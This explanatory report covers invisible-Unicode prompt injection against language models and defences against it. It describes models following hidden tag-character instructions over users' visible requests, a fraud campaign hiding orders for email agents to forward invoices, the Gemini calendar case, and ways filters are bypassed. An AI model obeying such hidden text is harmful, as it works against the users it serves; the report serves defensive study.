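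On 5 August, the researchers tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash through the companies' developer interfaces. Each model produced the code in all six trials. The researchers then added a visible request for an answer with no introduction, reminder or closing line, which contradicted the hidden instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden text in all six trials and Grok in five, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible request every time. The reasoning displayed in Grok's chat interface included both the conflict and the decision to follow the invisible text.

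A visible warning to ignore any instructions in the pasted text was far more effective. Whatever its wording, it suppressed the code in all but one or two trials. But a student, or the target of an attack, would have to suspect something before adding one.

The researchers also tried two newer models in their chat products. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react to the hidden text. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarized them and said it had not followed them. These results may not apply to models released since, because behaviour changed so much between versions of Claude.

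### Use by criminals

The largest known criminal use of tag characters didn't involve instructions for an AI system. Researchers at Microsoft had written a rule to detect hidden prompts in emails. At first it also flagged messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, so they excluded those. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

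Most of the messages offered business loans and came from about 150 web domains with names such as "digitalcapitalboost". The researchers examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The senders had placed a single invisible tag character, U+E0020, inside words that a spam filter might look for, such as between the "fun" and "ding" of "funding". This is the same kind of attack as Boucher's original, but with a different character.

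The campaign ran almost entirely on weekdays and peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. The senders' use of tag characters fell sharply after 15 May. The wider phishing campaign had begun before they adopted the characters, and it continued without them.

The disguise seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's email protection. Over 99% of the messages triggered checks that didn't depend on detecting the tag characters, such as checks on the reputation of the sender and the links. But Microsoft combines many kinds of evidence, and a system that relies mainly on an email's wording could have been easier to fool.

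A smaller campaign in October 2026 did try to give orders to AI agents. The email security company Sublime Security detected it on 22 October, and Trent (2026) describes the company's findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a report on the campaign dated 26 October.

The emails contained fake invoices for around $88,000 from a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. They appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or a co-founder, included an invented earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. All of this was ordinary invoice fraud aimed at a person.

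Each email also contained an instruction to an AI agent, written in tag characters inside a section that the attacker had formatted to be invisible too. The instruction was to forward the email and its PDF invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attacker wasn't trying to steal data this time. If an agent with permission to send mail had obeyed, the payments department would have received the invoice from inside the company, which could have made it look as if the controller had already accepted it.

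Sublime Security tested the emails on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some identified the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't report any agent forwarding an invoice, so the campaign is evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but not yet that it works for them.

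## Defences, their costs and who applies them

Most of the defences process text before it reaches the tokenizer, in software that the application's developer controls. The order of the steps matters. In Boucher's payment example, deleting every invisible character removes the override that makes 4321 display as 1234, but the model still receives 4321, so the attack still works.

### Direction and deletion characters

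A program should therefore first handle the characters that move or remove others. In his thesis, Boucher proposes running Unicode's bidirectional algorithm, which display software uses to arrange mixed scripts, and then storing the text in the order it would appear. This turns 4321 back into 1234 and undoes the nested swaps.

This defence causes problems for languages written from right to left. Computers store Hebrew and Arabic with the first letter first, and models learn them in that form. If a developer rearranged a genuine Hebrew sentence to match its left-to-right order on the screen, the model would receive every word spelled backwards. To avoid this, the program would have to rearrange only the text that explicit control characters affect. For applications with a screen, Boucher also suggests removing the control characters from the displayed text, so that the user sees 4321 too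 and can notice that something is wrong.

To defend against deletion characters, a program has to carry out each backspace, not just drop it, or the letter that the backspace was meant to delete will remain. Boucher suspects that few applications have a legitimate use for these characters, so a developer could also have the program raise a warning whenever one appears.

Warnings can also be false alarms. In 2021, GitHub searched more than a billion commits, or submitted changes to code, for direction controls that lacked a closing character. The search flagged 7,444 commits, which led to 2,096 files that were still public, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Boucher suspects that programming tools had carelessly inserted most of these characters. Reviewers would rarely see a false alarm, however, because the search flagged fewer than one commit in 100,000.

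### Invisible characters

For many applications, Boucher recommends removing a standard set of invisible characters. This stops zero-width attacks completely, but some languages need those characters. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep a prefix from running into the rest of a verb, as in *mi-khāham*, "I want". In Sinhala, the word "Sri" in the name of Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner that merges two letters. Joiners also combine emoji. A woman, a joiner and a laptop display as one picture of a woman at a computer, but without the joiner they display as two pictures.

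Graves warns that removing zero-width characters can damage Indic scripts and emoji, and recommends removing only the patterns that attackers use to encode messages. Such a pattern would be easy to recognize in the 96 zero-width characters that spell "Reply VIOLET", but not in the single joiner that split "about" in Boucher's translation example. A better rule for that attack checks the neighbouring letters, since a joiner has almost no use between two Latin letters. The standards for international domain names already allow joiners only in certain contexts.

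Tag characters are easier to remove because their main remaining use is in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post from Amazon Web Services, provides a filter in two programming languages and explains how a simpler filter can fail.

Java stores each tag character as a pair of 16-bit numbers called surrogates. U+E0001, for example, is DB40 followed by DC01. A filter often recommended online goes through the text once and removes every complete pair. An attacker can defeat it with the sequence DB40 DB40 DC01 DC01, because removing the middle pair joins the outer two surrogates into a new tag character. AWS's version also removes unpaired surrogates and repeats until nothing changes. In Python, which treats each code point as one unit, a single pass is enough.

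Developers should test the published code before relying on it. The Java version checks only the last 16 bits of each code point for unpaired surrogate halves, so it also deletes some valid characters, including rare Chinese ones such as U+2D800. The Python version won't run until someone removes a comment written in Java's notation.

AWS accepts that its filter turns the three flags into plain black ones. A developer can avoid this by keeping the complete flag sequences, as Microsoft did when it excluded them from its detection rule. AWS also warns that many models can reassemble a tag character from two separate halves. An attacker could place other characters between the halves and tell the model to ignore them, but the text would then be visible.

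A filter for the tag block also misses other invisible characters that can encode text. In *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), the security company FireTail hid a prompt in an emoji and told a model to decode it by taking the last byte of each invisible character's code and adding 16. The model then followed the hidden commands. The formula fits the variation selectors from U+E0100 to U+E01EF, which AWS's filter leaves in place. Removing those too would affect Chinese and Japanese text that relies on them.

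Developers also have to decide whether to clean suspicious text or block it. Cleaning lets harmless messages through but discards evidence of an attack, so Microsoft recommends treating tag characters outside flags as a strong warning sign. Cisco published a detection rule that responds to more than ten tag characters. It would miss an email with only a few split words like "fun-ding", but two Welsh flags would set it off because each contains six tag characters. AWS also offers a blocking service and advises customers to try it on their ordinary traffic first.

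### What Unicode normalization changes

Normalization rewrites different encodings of the same text into one form. Unicode's standard forms don't define "the same text" by its appearance, so applying them isn't enough to meet Boucher's condition for a safe model.

Unicode recognizes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character. The letter é can be stored as the single code point U+00E9 or as an e followed by the combining accent U+0301. Normalizing text to NFC breaks such characters into their parts, puts the accents in a fixed order and recombines them where Unicode allows it. Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes formatting variants, such as the ligature ﬁ and the separate letters f and i. Normalizing to NFKC also replaces these variants before recombining the parts.

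Unicode normalisation doesn't change Cyrillic а to Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters. It also leaves zero-width characters, direction controls and tag characters in place. One form of normalisation, NFKC, replaces some look-alikes, including the bold and italic alphabets made for mathematics, but it can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25.

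Another operation, NFKC_Casefold, also converts capitals to lower case and removes "default ignorable" characters, which software normally hides if it doesn't support them. These include zero-width characters, direction controls, variation selectors and tag characters, but not the backspace. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers such as usernames, where losing capitals and Persian joiners matters less than in ordinary prose. NFKC_Casefold fails on the payment example because it removes direction controls without restoring the order of the text.

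Unicode publishes a "confusables" mapping for look-alike characters as part of its security standard. The mapping assigns each character a representative, so that Cyrillic а becomes Latin a. Software applies it to two strings and compares the results, which Unicode calls skeletons. If the skeletons match, a reader could confuse the strings.

The table below shows the effect of these operations on one string. The string appears on screen as "Soufflé", but it contains a Cyrillic о, a zero-width space, a ligature, a separate accent and the Unicode tag character for an exclamation mark.

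| Operation | Characters stored afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | S, Cyrillic о, zero-width space, u, ﬄ, e, combining accent, tag ! |
| NFC | S, Cyrillic о, zero-width space, u, ﬄ, é, tag ! |
| NFKC | S, Cyrillic о, zero-width space, u, f, f, l, é, tag ! |
| NFKC_Casefold | s, Cyrillic о, u, f, f, l, é |
| Confusables skeleton of the previous line | s, Latin o, u, f, f, l, e, combining accent |

The skeleton keeps the accent separate because the procedure works with decomposed characters. It isn't suitable as model input, because the mapping also changes m to rn and the digit 1 to the letter l. For example, the skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern".

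### Look-alike letters

Developers need a narrower mapping for text that a model will read. Boucher calls building one a "daunting task" because Unicode is so large. He took the look-alikes for *Bad Characters* from a Unicode list. A mapping based on that list would undo them, but an attacker can choose characters that the list omits. A mapping that always replaced Cyrillic а with Latin a would also corrupt genuine Russian text.

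Boucher suggests checking which scripts occur within each word. People often mix languages in a sentence, as in "Hello папа", but rarely mix scripts within a word. When a word does mix scripts, the program can stop and raise an alarm, or convert the letters to whichever script dominates. Discarding the word would let attackers delete words of their choice.

A word's dominant script isn't always clear. In Boucher's example of a mixed word, папа with two Latin a's, each script supplies two letters. The check also needs exceptions for languages such as Japanese, which routinely comb

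ines scripts within words. It misses look-alikes from the same alphabet, such as the capital I that replaced the l in the fake PayPal address. It also misses words written entirely in another script, such as the Cyrillic "соре", which looks like the English word "cope".

The Rust compiler already gave a warning of this kind when Boucher tested compilers. His test programs had two functions that both appeared to be called "sayHello", one with a Latin H and one with a Cyrillic Н. The Rust compiler accepted the program but warned that the name contained confusable letters from different scripts. A programmer can check such a warning, but an automatic translation service would need a rule for what to do next.

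### Reading the text from an image

Boucher's most general defence turns the text into an image and reads it back with OCR. It needs no list of dangerous characters and works with an existing model without retraining. He tested it on the examples he had made to attack Facebook's English–French translator, 500 for each technique. A Python program applied the control characters and drew each sentence in Unifont, then the OCR program Tesseract read the image.

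The OCR defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also reduced the translator's baseline BLEU score by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread unaltered sentences. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often, so the protection weakened as their number grew. Boucher expects better OCR to reduce the drop in BLEU score.

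The test conditions favoured the defence. Boucher had tuned Tesseract on the same font he used to draw the sentences, and he had made the attacks for a translator without OCR. When he and his colleagues later designed attacks for systems that read images, accents were enough to cause serious errors. The success against deletions also depended on the Python step before the OCR, because an ordinary image program may not carry out backspaces.

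Converting text to an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR) removes instructions hidden in tag characters, because those characters are invisible in the image. Microsoft's email protection can render a message as an image and analyse the text it extracts. It combines the result with other checks, so an OCR error alone need not determine whether a message gets through.

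### The tokenizer and the model

Boucher's doubts about better tokenizers apply here too, because altered text would still be unfamiliar to the model and reordered text would still arrive in the wrong order. Graves calls filtering at the tokenizer "the most robust defense" against hidden instructions, because the model never receives them. The two positions are compatible, since Boucher is discussing a tokenizer that represents unusual characters better, whereas Graves wants one that discards them. Filtering at the tokenizer would protect every application built on the model, including those whose developers have never heard of tag characters. But it would harm Persian text and emoji as much as an earlier filter would, and it would not stop attacks that use homoglyphs or scrambled letters. Graves based the proposal on his attack results and did not test it.

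He also suggests two measures for models that can run code. One is to flag programs that decode Unicode characters, for instance with Python's "ord" function, which returns a character's code point. Programmers use "ord" for many ordinary purposes, so its presence alone should not trigger an alarm. The other is to train models not to follow instructions they have decoded from hidden text. This training could also help when a filter misses an encoding, but it would not protect a translation system that has received the wrong digits.

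### Who made changes

Boucher and Anderson reported Trojan Source, their attack on source code, to 13 companies and open-source organizations between 25 July and 4 August 2021. The recipients had until 1 November, 99 days after the first report, to prepare for the attack's publication. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers report flaws affecting many products, later brought the number of recipients to 19. Five companies paid rewards totalling $11,232.

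The thesis abstract mentions patches to "dozens" of compilers, editors and code repositories, and the chapter describes eleven by name. GitHub began to warn about direction controls, and the editor Visual Studio Code made them visible. The Rust and GCC compilers added warnings. The developers of the Julia language, who had received no advance notice, banned unclosed controls in comments and strings after the announcement. Many of these changes were partial. GitHub, for example, added no protection against versions of the attack that use homoglyphs or zero-width characters.

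Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". It argued that the problem lay in code written to confuse reviewers, and that the Java team doesn't provide review tools. Boucher accepts that editors can also block the attack, but he warns that this lets compiler and editor developers leave the work to each other. He prefers protection in the compiler because it covers programmers whatever editor they use. The Unicode Consortium formed a working group on the problem and has since published a standard for handling source code.

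The response to *Bad Characters* was much weaker. Boucher notified the organizations whose language systems he had broken and proposed defences, including OCR and input cleaning. More than two years later, he found "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which by then resisted homoglyphs and invisible characters but remained vulnerable to direction controls.

Boucher's main explanation is that security teams and language-model teams can each expect the other to fix the problem, even within one company. He adds that retraining a large model takes time and money, and that data scientists are less used to issuing urgent fixes than systems programmers are. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because several of his proposed defences change only the input.

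The way Boucher reported the two problems may also have affected how companies responded. For Trojan Source, he set a deadline, obtained official vulnerability numbers and publicized the attack widely. He noticed that companies paid more attention once the reports carried those numbers. For the language systems, he only notified contacts at the companies, since he thought their reward programmes would not cover such flaws. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether machine-learning teams responded differently because of their habits or because they were under less pressure.

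Rewards can also work against a coordinated response. In a blog post about *Talking Trojan*, a paper on these disclosures, Boucher describes a conflict between company reward programmes and the platforms that notify many companies at once. According to the thesis, companies typically don't pay for flaws reported through the CERT Coordination Center. A researcher who wants the money has a reason to report to a few companies separately and not tell the others.

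### Google and hidden text in Gemini

In 2025, a dispute over Gemini again raised the question of who was responsible. FireTail reported to Google on 18 September that Gemini read instructions written in tag characters. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* lists Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as vulnerable in FireTail's tests, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as removing the characters. The entry for Claude is doubtful, since later tests by Graves and by Aiersilan and colleagues found that Claude models could read and follow such text.

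vict0ni, in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, describes the test that he and his colleagues at FireTail ran on Google Calendar. They sent an invitation that appeared to have the title "Meeting", but Gemini read it as "Meeting. It is optional." Another invitation caused Gemini to name Barack Obama as the organizer and to give a different meeting link. The recipient didn't have to accept an invitation for Gemini to read it.

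Google decided to take no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, it told FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning deceiving a person, and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". This argument is reasonable, because anyone who can send an invitation can also put a false organizer or a malicious link in plain sight, and in the calendar test the victim still had to believe the information and act on it.

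But recipients can check a lie they can see, whereas hidden text reaches them only as a statement from their own assistant. Google's argument also depends on the assistant only reporting what it reads. In an example from AWS's post, an email assistant follows a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone. FireTail's chief executive advised companies to turn off Gemini's automatic access to mail and calendars until Google fixed the problem.

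Google did act on another attack that could trigger unauthorized actions. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), the security company SafeBreach showed that messages with commands in a foreign language or in links that aren't read aloud could trick users into approving actions by Gemini. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and Google improved its content classifiers in mid-November. That change addressed a different technique, so it doesn't show that Gemini stopped reading tag characters.

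Later evidence suggests that Google hadn't fixed the problem, at least outside its calendar. Almost eleven months after FireTail's report, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed Aiersilan and colleagues' hidden instructions in tests through Google's developer interface. Developers who build on that interface therefore can't assume that Google removes the characters for them.
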